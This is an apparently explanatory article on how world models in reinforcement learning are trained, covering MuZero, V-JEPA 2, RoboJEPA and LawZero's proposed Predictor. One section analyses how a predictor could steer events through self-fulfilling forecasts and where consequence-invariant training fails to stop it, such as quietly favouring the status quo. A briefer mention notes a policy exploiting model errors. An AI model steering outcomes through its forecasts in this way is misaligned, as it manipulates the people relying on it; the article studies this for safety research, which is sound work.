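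With the policy prior restored, search improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The prior directs the search towards moves the agent already favours, which are the moves for which the model is accurate. In Cart Pole, simulated paths had smaller errors under the prior than when all moves were weighted equally.

This comes close to the test of replacing the selector and keeping the model, and the new search pursued the same reward as the old one. The failure has at least two possible sources, the loss and the data generated by the agent's own play, and the experiment doesn't separate them. He and colleagues also studied only MuZero's basic loss and warn against extending their results to agents with extra loss terms.

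### What the hidden states contain

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, plotted the internal states of agents trained on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car's situation consists of two numbers, its position and its velocity, and the agent had four numbers in which to store it. The network recovered most of the two-dimensional layout, although no part of the loss asked for it. It also warped that layout, pushing apart situations that look alike but have very different values.

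A single value probably recovered two dimensions partly because the loss also covers the steps that follow. Two situations with the same value now will usually have different values after some sequence of actions, so the network has to represent them differently. There was also little to leave out in Mountain Car, since position and velocity both affect how soon the car reaches the top.

De Vries and colleagues also compared two paths through the model's internal space. They produced one by encoding each real observation along a successful run, and the other by encoding only the first observation and rolling the model forward through the same actions. The two paths should coincide, but they repeatedly went through different regions. When the researchers added a loss term to tie the paths together, which MuZero lacks, agents learned Mountain Car faster but showed no benefit on Cart Pole.

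In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues studied what the internal state keeps in larger games. They trained a decoder, a network that turns internal states back into pictures of the game, for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoded boards were accurate on familiar positions and stayed recognisable over a few imagined moves, but were blurred after 20. The Atari pictures were worse, with blurry ghosts in Ms. Pacman and no ball in Breakout.

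These pictures overstate how much of the screen ordinary MuZero preserves, because the decoder's loss also trained the rest of the network to preserve it. In Breakout, Guei and colleagues varied the weight of that loss. The pictures were mostly wrong at a weight of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more, but the agents' scores showed no clear trend. Much of the improvement in the pictures evidently didn't help the agents play.

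An object missing from a decoded picture may still be represented in the state. An agent that averages 359 points in Breakout almost certainly tracks the ball. Reconstruction and value prediction lose different details. The ball covers only a few pixels, so leaving it out barely raises a decoder's reconstruction error, but ignoring it would make a value estimate badly wrong.

Guei and colleagues also explain how an inaccurate model can still support strong play. In Go, the values of imagined positions were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and much of the error cancelled out because the search averages many of them. Averaging made no difference in Pong because the errors were consistently in one direction. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations.

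*VPFlow* (2026) compares training a model to predict values with training it to predict its own next internal state, in tasks where an agent learns from recorded data to reach a goal. Over 16 imagined steps, the value-trained model drifted further from the true internal states than the state-trained model did, but its value errors were smaller and the agent still reached the goal.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three agents on simple physical control tasks. DreamerV3 learns from reconstruction and reward, TD-MPC2 from reward without reconstruction, and LeWM only from predicting its own internal states. They rolled each model forward through recorded actions and compared its predicted states with its encoding of what really happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could solve the tasks even though their predictions matched poorly. In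 Cart Pole, the predictions of all three models that learned from images were visibly wrong within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time.

LeWM was trained without reward, and its predictions were still too poor for good control, so inaccurate dynamics are not limited to models trained on value. Much of the problem was velocity, which a single image does not show. The test episodes also came from a random policy, so the reward-trained agents may have done worse because they were tested on unfamiliar states, as in the experiments of He and colleagues.

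### How much one value target puts into a model

Unlike these experiments, *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) controlled what the model needed to know, using artificial images. Four slowly changing numbers made up the task state and shaped part of each image, and a distractor that varied much more shaped the rest. Vakalis trained a Dreamer-style model on the images, froze it, and fitted a linear probe to predict the four numbers from its internal state. The probe was scored by R², the share of the variation it accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. A linear probe on the images themselves reached about 0.85.

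When Vakalis trained the model on a single value target, a fixed weighted sum of the four numbers, the model's R² was 0.49 for that sum and 0.10 for the whole task state. Training the same model on all four numbers raised R² for the task state to 0.765. When the value target was built from the distractor, the model represented the distractor with an R² of 0.87, so it learned to represent whatever the reward depended on, whether or not that was useful.

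The first two models also differed in how they encoded their targets and in their output layers, so that gap alone proves little. Vakalis therefore held the rest of the design fixed and varied the number of independent targets from one to four. In each case, the probe could recover as many task directions as there were targets. Giving a single target more weight did not add a direction, and shuffling the targets between examples removed the effect.

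The same count appeared when the targets went through the model's own value output, with R² for the whole task state, averaged over three runs, rising from 0.11 to 0.27, 0.47 and 0.55. As in the three-outcome arithmetic, each independent value function adds one constraint to the trained network, and giving more weight to an existing one adds none.

Despite this result, MuZero may still know more than one thing about a game. It learns from many targets, and Grimm and colleagues suggest that this variety may explain its strength. Vakalis's targets were also simple weighted sums, and the probe could miss information that a network stores in a more complex form. Letcher and colleagues recovered much more from few goals, but they used exact knowledge of the rewards and a procedure built to extract a model.

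Vakalis also found a case where the number of value targets does not matter. In a control task that showed all four numbers plainly in every image, a model trained only on reconstruction represented all four. Adding one value target or the full set did not change this, and the agent with one target earned at least 90% of the reward of the agent with the full set. A value target limits what a model represents only when no other training signal provides the missing information. This is the case for MuZero but not for Dreamer, which also trains on reconstruction. What a model represents therefore depends on all its training signals, and an agent with a narrow reward can have a model that represents much more than the reward requires.

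Training only to predict observations also leaves things out, because it selects facts by how much they improve the forecast. In another environment, Vakalis hid a number that affected how the observations changed over time but was invisible in any single frame. A simple calculation on the input recovered it with an R² of 0.81. Probes could not find it in models trained to predict the next observation, because representing it would have reduced their loss by only about a third of one per cent. When Vakalis added an output to predict the number, one training run learned it, with an R² of 0.78. Another run learned it only after Vakalis gave the new loss term ten times the weight.

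## How is a model trained for predictive accuracy alone?

In the classical alternative to MuZero's training, developers record what happened after each action, then train the model to assign the highest possible probability to those outcomes.

### The likelihood loss

This is called maximum-likelihood training. Suppose the record holds N steps, each with a state s_i, an action a_i and the state s′_i that followed. The loss is

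L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ_i log p̃_θ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)

Each term is the log loss from the bridge forecast. With enough data, the average equals the standard Kullback–Leibler loss plus a constant for the environment's own randomness. No model can reduce that constant, so the same models minimize both losses.

Suppose the bridge lifted on 30 of 100 recorded evenings. A forecast q has a loss of −0.3 ln q − 0.7 ln(1 − q), with slope (q − 0.3) / (q(1 − q)). The slope depends only on the forecast and the recorded frequency of lifts. It is zero at q = 0.3, where the loss is 0.61. The double-weighted forecaster, which puts the chance of a lift at about 18%, has a loss of 0.66. A driver in a hurry and a driver who likes watching boats would get the same 30% forecast, because what happens after a turn doesn't depend on what the driver wants.

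The model needn't predict reward either, if the planner gets its goal from somewhere else.

When the prediction is an image or a long list of numbers, developers often replace the log loss with a distance between prediction and outcome. Squared error is the maximum-likelihood loss if the errors follow a bell curve of fixed width. Absolute error is the maximum-likelihood loss if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails.

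The choice of loss matters when the network outputs a single prediction but several outcomes are possible, because squared error pulls the prediction to the mean and absolute error pulls it to the median. Suppose the bridge lifts on 45% of evenings. The bridge trip then takes 19 minutes on average, so the driver should take the 18-minute ring road. But the median bridge trip takes 10 minutes, so a planner that relies on the median will choose the bridge. The shape of the loss causes this error, although it looks like outcome bias. The model would make the same error if the planner were maximizing trip time, so the selector's objective plays no part.

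### A robot that plans with a reward-free model

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot controller that Meta researchers built on this plan. They trained it in two stages and gave the robot its goals only afterwards.

The first stage used more than a million hours of internet video, with no record of actions. The researchers hid patches of each clip and trained an encoder and a predictor to fill them in. The target was the encoder's own description of each hidden patch, so the network never had to produce pixels:

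‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y)) ‖₁

Here x is the clip with patches missing, y is the full clip, Δ marks the hidden positions, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute errors. Ē is a slowly updated copy of the encoder E, and sg is a stop-gradient. Without these safeguards, the encoder could reach zero loss by giving every video the same description. The stop-gradient is there to prevent this collapse, not to keep a goal out of the model.

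An encoder that predicts its own descriptions can drop unpredictable details. The researchers count this as an advantage because the model can keep the path of a moving object without recording the exact position of each blade of grass. MuZero's model also leaves things out, but reward doesn't determine which details this encoder drops. People still chose its training videos, and they filtered the largest collection to favour scenes resembling those in four datasets of human activity.

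In the second stage the researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with about 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a remotely controlled Franka robot arm. The predictor received the encoded frames, the arm's position, orientation and gripper opening, and the change in those quantities as the action. It learned to predict the encoding of the next frame, a quarter of a second later. The loss was the sum of the absolute error one step ahead and the error after the predictor had run for two steps on its own output. The researchers used no reward and ignored any labels for the task or for success. They kept failed attempts in the data because the predictor can also learn the effects of actions from a missed grasp.

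The goal arrives as a photograph. The planner encodes it as z_g and looks for the actions that minimise

‖ P(a; s, z) − z_g ‖₁

where P(a; s, z) is the predicted encoding after actions a, starting from arm state s and encoded frame z. The search, called the cross-entropy method, samples 800 candidates from a bell curve, refits the curve to the best of them and repeats this ten times. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture and plans again, which takes 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. No weights change during any of this. To ask for something else, the operator supplies a different photograph.

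Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained to imitate robot demonstrations, which they had fine-tuned on the same source of robot data.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 with planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
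| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the differences on the cup are too large to be luck, but the difference between 75% and 70% for carrying a box is too small to be meaningful. The planner did better at pick-and-place than at grasping alone, probably because people had done part of the planning. For pick-and-place, it received three photographs as goals, the first showing the object in the gripper, and moved from one to the next on a fixed schedule.

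The researchers also fine-tuned Cosmos, a video generation model, and used it for planning. It took four minutes per action, reached the target position in 80% of trials, and never completed a pick-and-place task.

The researchers also had to keep the planner within the range where the model was accurate. They limited each action to about 13 centimetres because larger movements were rare in the data. MuZero's policy prior does a similar job, but the researchers set this limit by hand. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked throughout.

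### What happened when researchers scaled it up

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) kept the frozen encoder (a newer version, V-JEPA 2.1), the absolute-error loss and the planner, but scaled up the predictor and its training data. They trained predictors of 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 15,022 hours of video from 23 datasets and 12 kinds of robot. The planner now received one photograph of the final state, with no intermediate goals.

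On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. A model half its size reached 60%, 30% and 21%. These figures can't be compared with the 2025 ones, because the data and the goals differ. Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a policy that takes text instructions, which completed 53% of pick-and-place attempts but 5% of grasps and no lifts. They suspect that its training data contained few instructions with verbs like "lift", which wouldn't affect a planner that is given a photograph instead of text.

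The researchers mainly wanted to know whether models with lower prediction error are more useful. For simple reaching in a simulated kitchen they were, and models trained with more compute both predicted and planned better. But when the arm had to get around an obstacle, a 300-million-parameter model outscored one with a billion parameters. The researchers attributed this to the training, in which models ran on their own output for only two steps. After they extended this to ten steps in the final phase and added higher-resolution images, planning improved steadily with compute.

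Accuracy has to be defined over some horizon and at some resolution, and the researchers revised both after seeing how well the planner performed. The loss still had no reward term. The researchers used the planner's needs to decide which predictions the model should get right, but not which outcomes it should favor.

Another successor, *Slot-JEPA* (2026), represents a scene as separate objects. In robot-arm tests with visual goals, it succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1, which never completed the placing task.

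All these models still output one future. *VJEPA* (2026), which despite its name is a separate proposal for a probabilistic version, notes that earlier planners in this family use deterministic predictors trained by regression. They therefore share the bridge planner's problem with medians. According to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), researchers have so far checked the probabilistic version only in theory and in toy experiments. *VJEPA* also describes a variant that shapes the internal representation so that distances approximate values, which makes planning easier. The goal would then shape the model's weights, so the model would no longer be trained separately from it.

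### LawZero's target is a posterior

A robot's predictor needs to forecast the next frame, while LawZero wants a Predictor that can answer any factual question and represent its uncertainty fairly. Maximum likelihood is a poor guide to uncertainty when data are scarce. If the bridge lifted on both of two recorded evenings, the maximum-likelihood forecast, the one that makes the record most probable, is 100%. The posterior forecast, which averages over the two theories about the bridge, is 48%.

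Bengio and colleagues give every valid statement its own variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. "Hello!" is not a valid statement, but "Yoshua uttered Hello!" is. The dataset D_n is a list of n statements observed to be true.

Most text enters that list as a report of who said what. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proofs enter as plain facts. In *The Scientist AI*, a plain-language overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with the claim that the Earth is flat. A model trained on the raw text would learn to repeat the claim. If each copy instead enters the data as "this person wrote that the Earth is flat", the model learns more about the people who write such things as the number of copies grows.

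Whether the claim is true then becomes a hidden variable. A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the data, and these must include any claim that someone has made. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, which training adjusts according to how well the statement explains the data. This is how the Predictor is meant to learn about facts that nobody observed directly. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the text must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, because it would have learned from raw text.

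The prior P₀ covers causal models, which are programs that compute each variable from its causes and some random noise. Shorter programs get more prior probability. Conditioning on the dataset gives the posterior,

P_n(·) = P₀(· | D_n)

and the training objective J must satisfy

J(P_n) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other predictor Q

Bengio and colleagues state the property J needs but do not specify a formula. One objective with this property is a weighted sum, over all questions, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior's answer to Q's. Nobody can compute the posterior for a problem of this size, so a usable objective has to approximate it indirectly, for example by penalising answers that contradict each other or the data.

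The dataset stays fixed during training, on the assumption that nobody chose it to steer the posterior. A Predictor at the minimum of its training objective would have no reason to seek more data. If two theories fit the record equally well, Fornasiere and colleagues write, the system "rests in that ambiguity and averages across both possibilities". Any wish to run an experiment that would decide between the theories has to come from outside the system.

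There is no trained Predictor to test yet. The March 2026 overview describes the work as under way, and the July 2026 paper lists empirical validation as future work. The paper's accuracy results are heavily conditional. One proposition holds that, with enough training, the Predictor will almost never be confident where the posterior is not, for example giving more than 95% where the posterior gives less than 90%. The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes that the trained Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask. The paper argues for this convergence, which is the hard part, but does not demonstrate it.

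### Shuffling the future

Even if the target has no preferences, training passes through many imperfect predictors on the way to it, and something in the process might favour those whose mistakes have convenient effects. Bengio and colleagues therefore add consequence-invariant training, in two versions.

Informally, training must not favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers have. This applies to the objective, the rule for updating weights and the rule for choosing among saved versions. The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of releasing its own answers. Training treats such a release as an outside intervention.

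The *RoboJEPA* revision tests this rule. No part of that loss rewarded success, but researchers changed the loss after watching models control robots. The paper's general description rules out letting deployment outcomes shape later Predictors, which seems to cover this case. But the formal wording covers only the objective, the update rule and the choice of saved version, so it might not rule out changes a developer makes between runs.

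The second version is mathematical. It divides all variables into the past, which includes the dataset and anything that could have caused it, and the future, which includes whatever the Predictor's released answers might affect. Now take a map σ that pairs every possible world with another, without leaving any out. The map qualifies as a shuffle if it keeps the past exactly as it was and preserves the prior probability of every event. Applying it to a predictor means asking the relabelled question:

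(σQ)(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

The objective and the training process are consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle,

J(σQ) = J(Q) and ν(σQ_t | σQ_{t−1}) = ν(Q_t | Q_{t−1})

where ν gives the probability that one training step turns the predictor Q_{t−1} into Q_t.

Suppose two firms are equally likely to win a contract, nothing in the record distinguishes them, and a published forecast can sway the decision toward the firm it favors. Predictor A gives the first firm 60%, and predictor B gives the second firm 60%, so a shuffle that swaps the firms turns A into B. Both have a divergence of 0.02 from the honest forecast of 50%, so an invariant objective must score them the same. If developers add a bonus whenever the first firm wins, A scores better than B and the objective fails the condition.

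The bonus case follows the paper's argument that the formal condition excludes the standard kind of consequence-seeking reward. The paper claims this without proving it, and leaves the exact relation between the two versions to future work. It does prove that the posterior is invariant. A shuffle changes neither the prior nor the dataset, so it can't change the posterior.

The condition applies to training, and an individual Predictor may break it. A half-trained network will almost certainly make lopsided errors, but the condition only requires that training be as likely to produce one lopsided error as its mirror image.

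This condition is hard to check from outside. To catch a violation, a tester would have to find a symmetry of the future that moves the events in question, then show that training treats the two sides differently. The condition also doesn't constrain training where the future is not symmetric. For example, if a bridge lift is less likely than no lift given the record, no symmetry can swap the two.

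### Steering on a ring, and on a line

Bengio and colleagues show what the condition buys with a position that moves one step at a time. Put it on a clock face with 12 numbers. At each turn it moves clockwise or anticlockwise, and the chance of a clockwise move equals the Predictor's published forecast of one, so long as the forecast lies between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range comes true, so accuracy alone can't choose between them. (The paper prints the rule with its inequality reversed, which would make only a 50% forecast come true.)

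A Predictor with the goal of keeping the position at 3 could forecast a 75% chance of a clockwise move from each of the five numbers before 3, 25% from each of the five after it, and 50% from 3 and 9. The position would then spend about a third of its time at 3, and 78% of its time at 3 or one step away. Without steering, it would spend a twelfth of its time at 3.

Suppose that, after deployment, chance moves the starting point by a random amount, so that all 12 numbers are equally likely. A shuffle can change that amount without affecting the past or the prior, for instance by moving everything five places on. This turns the Predictor that steers to 3 into one that steers to another number. An invariant Predictor has to equal all its shifted copies, so it must give the same forecast from every number and cannot steer to a chosen one. Invariance to this shuffle alone would still allow a 75%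 forecast everywhere, which would make the position drift clockwise but keep every number equally likely.

Invariant training gives a weaker guarantee. A single run might by accident produce a Predictor that steers to 3, but if the random starting weights also don't favour any number, a run that steers to 8 is just as likely.

The number line has no random offset, and its protection is weaker. The position starts at 0 and the rule for each step is the same. The available shuffle is a mirror that swaps left and right, and it requires the prior to treat every possible released forecast alike. Write b(z) for the forecast of a rightward step from position z, minus one half. Invariance under the mirror requires

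b(−z) = −b(z)

A Predictor that pulls the position towards +5 pushes it right from both −2 and +2. This violates the equation, which requires the pushes at −2 and +2 to be opposite.

A Predictor that pulls towards 0 pushes right from −2 and left from +2, which satisfies the equation. If it forecasts a 75% chance of moving towards 0 and a 25% chance of moving away, it would keep the position at exactly 0 about a third of the time in the long run. An unsteered position would typically be about 10 steps away after 100 moves. The condition therefore doesn't prevent steering towards the centre of the symmetry. That centre may well be the status quo, such as today's price when a rise and a fall are equally likely, and a system that quietly kept things where they are could matter a great deal.

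A fully trained Predictor should not do this, because the posterior averages over all the forecasts it might release and so gives 50% everywhere. The gap applies to Predictors that have not reached the target and to whatever component picks among forecasts that would all come true.

The authors add a second limit, which is that protection for an event grows with the number of shuffles that map it to other, non-overlapping events that the Predictor's questions can express. They don't analyse how many such shuffles exist in a realistic world. The paper's bound on dangerous predictors uses invariance only informally, as a reason to expect that training won't concentrate on those predictors.

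### Separating beliefs from forecasts

For a concrete design, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective in two:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D_n) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

Q_past holds the answers about the dataset, its causes and the mechanisms that explain it. Q_future holds the forecasts, including those about the effects of deployment. The first term fits Q_past to the dataset. The second makes Q_future agree with Q_past, and the stop-gradient keeps forecasting errors from changing Q_past.

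After the bridge has lifted two evenings in a row, the network's belief that it will lift next time is 48%, which implies an average trip of 19.7 minutes. Suppose the network's forecast for a driver who takes the bridge is still 16 minutes. Training could remove the mismatch by raising the forecast to 19.7 minutes or by lowering the belief to 30%. Lowering the belief would let a forecast about an action's consequences change the network's belief about the bridge. The stop-gradient prevents this, so the forecasting term can only raise the forecast.

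The construction relies on the future obeying the same causal mechanisms as the past, so that beliefs formed from the record can inform a forecast. The authors have not yet determined whether the construction satisfies their formal condition.

The formula also doesn't settle how to protect the beliefs when one network produces both kinds of answer from the same weights. The second term still adjusts those weights to improve the forecasts, which can shift the beliefs as a side effect. A stop-gradient on the beliefs doesn't prevent this, because it blocks only the direct path. Assran and colleagues avoided the problem by freezing the encoder before they trained the robot's predictor, so the predictor's training couldn't change it. Freezing isn't possible for a single Predictor that keeps learning about both past and future.

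## Is a model trained to predict value pursuing it?

Every prediction target in MuZero's loss depends on reward, whereas V-JEPA 2's loss has no reward term. This dependence doesn't by itself show that training pushes MuZero's model towards high reward. One reader drew that conclusion in the discussion of *EfficientZero*, a 2021 forum post by gwern about a version of MuZero that needs far less data, writing that the predictor network "only knows that it should produce stuff that gives more reward".

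In the same thread, Vanessa Kosoy described the reward term better, as a measure of the difference between the rewards the agent observed and the rewards the network predicted. That difference is smallest when the prediction is right, whether the reward was high or low.

### Penalising errors and rewarding high scores

In board games, MuZero's value loss is the squared error (z − v)², where v is the predicted result and z is the real one. Suppose the network predicts 0.9 for a position and MuZero goes on to lose, so z is −1. The loss is 3.61, and its gradient pushes the prediction down towards −1, where the loss would be zero.

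A network that learned only to output high numbers would predict +1 for every position. If MuZero won half its games and lost the other half, this network's average loss would be 2, while a network that always predicted 0 would have an average loss of 1. To get the behaviour the reader described, developers would need a loss such as −v, which falls whenever the prediction rises, regardless of what happened in the game.

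For Atari, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the squared error with a cross-entropy loss, which they found more stable. The network spreads probability over 601 possible values, and a target of 3.7 becomes a weight of 0.7 on 4 and 0.3 on 3. The loss is lowest when the network reproduces those weights, so, like the squared error, it penalises a prediction that is too high.

The reader's comment is more accurate about the policy term. This term trains the network to match the search's visit counts, which tend to be higher for moves with high estimated value, so training raises the probability of moves that look rewarding. The term is still a prediction loss, but it trains the network to predict the choices of a search that optimizes for reward.

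Reinforcement learning can also train a model purely for accuracy. Zidan and colleagues describe RLVR-World, which fine-tunes a world model with reinforcement learning, using the quality of its predictions as the reward. To tell whether training favours good outcomes, one has to look at what the reward or loss measures.

### A model that does raise value

In the three-outcome example, with outcomes worth 3, 1 and 2, accuracy-only training gives the true probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Value-equivalent training accepts any model whose average predicted value is 2. Neither method rewards a model for predicting an average above 2.

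Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, proposed a loss that does gain from it. They train the model and the policy on a single objective, which is to produce sequences of events that are both realistic and rewarding. They note that most model-based methods, including those that train the model to predict value, give the model and the policy different objectives, and they cite MuZero as an example. Under their objective, the best model is

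q*(τ) = p(τ) R(τ) / Σ_τ′ p(τ′) R(τ′)

where τ is a sequence of states and actions, p(τ) is its true probability and R(τ) is its total discounted reward. In the example, the first outcome gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, the second gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the third gets nothing. Dividing by the total of 2 gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The average value inside the model is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5, although the action is really worth 2.

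A planner that trusted this model would choose the action over a guaranteed 2.3 and lose 0.3 on average. To prevent this, Eysenbach and colleagues also change the reward that the policy receives inside the model:

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r(s,a) + log [ p(s′|s,a) / q(s′|s,a) ] − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

The first term is the logarithm of the ordinary reward, which has to be positive, and the last is a constant. The middle term is the correction. It is negative for any step that the model imagines more often than it really happens. They prove that for every model q and every policy π,

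log E_π[ Σ γ^t r ] ≥ E_q[ Σ γ^t r̃ ]

The left side is the log of the policy's true return, and the right side is its corrected return inside the model. Raising the right side therefore raises a lower bound on the true return.

With a single random step, the right side is the model's average of log R + log(p/q). The left side is the log of the true average, ln 2, or 0.69. The accurate model scores 0.55, because averaging logs undervalues a gamble. A model that always predicts the best outcome scores ln 3 + ln 0.5, or 0.41. If the model instead assigns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, the outcome worth 3 scores ln 3 + ln(0.5/0.75) and the outcome worth 1 scores ln 1 + ln(0.5/0.25). Both equal ln 2, so this optimistic model's score exactly matches the log of the true average. A guaranteed 2.3 scores 0.83, so the policy correctly prefers it to the gamble.

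The correction also rules out the third state. Its true probability is 0, so log(p/q) is minus infinity for any model that assigns it positive probability. This kind of optimism only shifts probability among possible outcomes, whereas a value-equivalent model may predict an impossible one.

The bound has two weaknesses. It is not generally tight over many steps, and the paper cites a proof of the formula for q* that covers a more complicated version with a learned discount. In that version, the best model may need to remember earlier steps even when the real environment depends only on the current state.

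### Optimism in practice

The true probabilities p are unknown in practice, so Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the correction with a classifier, a network that learns to tell real steps from imagined ones. If C is the probability it gives to a step being real, log[C/(1 − C)] estimates log(p/q). In the example, the first outcome has probability 0.5 in real steps and 0.75 in imagined ones. The ideal classifier gives it a C of 0.4, and 0.4/0.6 equals 0.5/0.75. The model is trained to maximise the value of the next state plus this log term, so its loss now rewards imagining good outcomes.

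The first test of this used a 10 × 10 grid where random drift could push the agent to any neighbouring square with equal probability. In the learned model, the drift pointed towards the goal. The agent learned the task faster than one that used standard Q-learning with the true dynamics.

In a second grid, the model was made to treat all the squares in each 3 × 3 block alike, so it misjudged obstacles. Without the correction, the agent tried to walk through a wall. With the correction, which penalised moves near obstacles, it found a way round.

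However, they dropped the correction on larger control tasks because it penalised the policy for trying anything the model predicted poorly, which discouraged exploration and hurt performance. The version they tested on simulated robots kept the optimistic model training but gave the policy the ordinary reward, so the guarantee no longer applied.

This version matched MBPO, a standard method that uses a model trained for accuracy, on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. The optimism may not explain those wins, since the researchers suspect that their model was more accurate about contact between objects. On a drawer-opening task, MBPO's value estimates were more inflated, perhaps because its policy had learned to exploit errors in the model.

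The learned physics did favour success. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would move towards the robot's gripper before the gripper had touched it. In another, it made a running "cheetah" more likely to stay upright after tripping. Both environments are deterministic, so the formula for q* rules out optimism by giving all the probability to the only possible outcome. The researchers explain that a network of limited size can't represent the motion exactly, which makes it look random. They say training then pushes this apparent randomness in a favourable direction, which is outcome bias in the strict sense.

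An earlier method, VMBPO, also trains the model and the policy together but doesn't take the log of the reward. Eysenbach and colleagues show that its objective is an upper bound on the return and favours risk. With its temperature set to 1, VMBPO would score the example's action at ln[(e³ + e)/2], or about 2.43, and choose it over a guaranteed 2.3. In a small test, VMBPO learned to head for a state with a slightly higher reward even though wind blew the agent out of it half the time, so it collected less reward overall.

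### Bias in either direction

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, add optimism to existing systems such as Dreamer as a way to explore. An agent with an accurate model of its own habits can settle for a mediocre routine because it has no data on anything better. To prevent this, their method is based on choosing the model that maximises

α(t) J(p, π) + (1/t) Σ log p(s′|s,a)

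The second term is the usual likelihood, averaged over the t recorded steps. J is the expected total reward of the policy π inside the model p, and α sets its weight. In the theory behind the method, α shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, but more slowly than 1/t, and the model converges to the truth. With a long record and α fixed at 0.5, the three-outcome example gives probabilities of 0.71, 0.29 and 0, and an average of 2.41.

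The optimistic Dreamer's mean score was 153% of human level on an Atari benchmark that allows little play, compared with 97% for the ordinary version.

Reversing the sign makes the model pessimistic. With α at −0.5, the formula gives probabilities of 0.29, 0.71 and 0, and an average of 1.59. Pessimism is useful in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent must learn from a fixed record and cannot try new actions. Its policy can find plans that look excellent only because the record contains no evidence against them. In *RAMBO-RL*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) train the model to lower the policy's value while still fitting the recorded data.

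| Training | Probabilities | Average value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2 |
| Value equivalence | Any with the first two equal | 2 |
| Joint model and policy training | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.5 |
| Likelihood plus half the value | 0.71, 0.29, 0 | 2.41 |
| Likelihood minus half the value | 0.29, 0.71, 0 | 1.59 |

The pessimism is strongest where data are missing. If the data never include the action, no likelihood term counteracts the adversarial training, and the model can assign all probability to the worst outcome, which is worth 1. Rigter and colleagues show that, with high probability, a policy's value under the worst model consistent with the data is no higher than its true value. RAMBO outperformed the leading methods on a standard offline benchmark, and tests without the adversarial training showed that it was crucial to this result.

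Both methods train the model with nearly the same update that reinforcement learning uses for a policy. An ordinary policy update makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Mete and colleagues apply this update to imagined next states, while Rigter and colleagues reverse it, making better-than-expected next states less likely. Rigter and colleagues point out that their model can be seen as an adversary's policy, whose "actions" are the next state and the reward. A model trained by either method can fairly be said to pursue high or low value, at least within the limits imposed by the data.

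Later work varies what the model is pessimistic about. *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a model to fit the data while minimising the policy's advantage over a reference policy, so the pessimism applies to the policy's improvement over the reference rather than its absolute score. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes adversarial training as a loss with one term that lowers value in situations outside the data and another for ordinary likelihood.

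A pessimistic model does not have outcome bias as defined earlier, because its errors lean away from what the objective favours. It still causes a similar problem for a scientist. For a drawbridge that nobody had recorded, an optimistic navigation model would predict that it stays down and a pessimistic one would predict that it lifts, and both predictions would be due to what the driver wants.

### Removing the search from MuZero

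MuZero's loss contains no such push in either direction, but its network can still choose moves without search. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents with search as usual, then had them play by sampling moves from the policy output alone. The median score across their eight tasks was 90.3, on a scale where full MuZero scores 100.

| Task | Score without search |
|---|---|
| Hero (Atari) | 100.3 |
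| Minipacman | 96.8 |
| Cheetah running | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman (Atari) | 92.5 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzle) | 88.1 |
| Humanoid standing | 87.7 |
| Go on a 9 × 9 board | 55.5 |
| Acrobot (balancing a double pendulum) | 32.6 |

The network alone solved 85% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 97% with search. It won 40% of its games against Pachi, a strong amateur Go program, compared with 72% with search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that search continued to give an advantage in Go throughout training. Planning matters most where a single wrong move can ruin a position.

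According to *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026), many popular algorithms act with the trained policy without search, and this works well in practice even in chess and Go.

The value output can also rank moves, but it was a poor guide by itself. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with breadth-first search, which ignores the policy output, tries every move and picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the real game's rules instead of the learned model. In Sokoban, trying each of the five moves once and picking the one with the highest value worked much worse than following the policy output. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the values are least accurate for moves the policy would rarely make. The policy output therefore provides most of the learned ability to choose moves.

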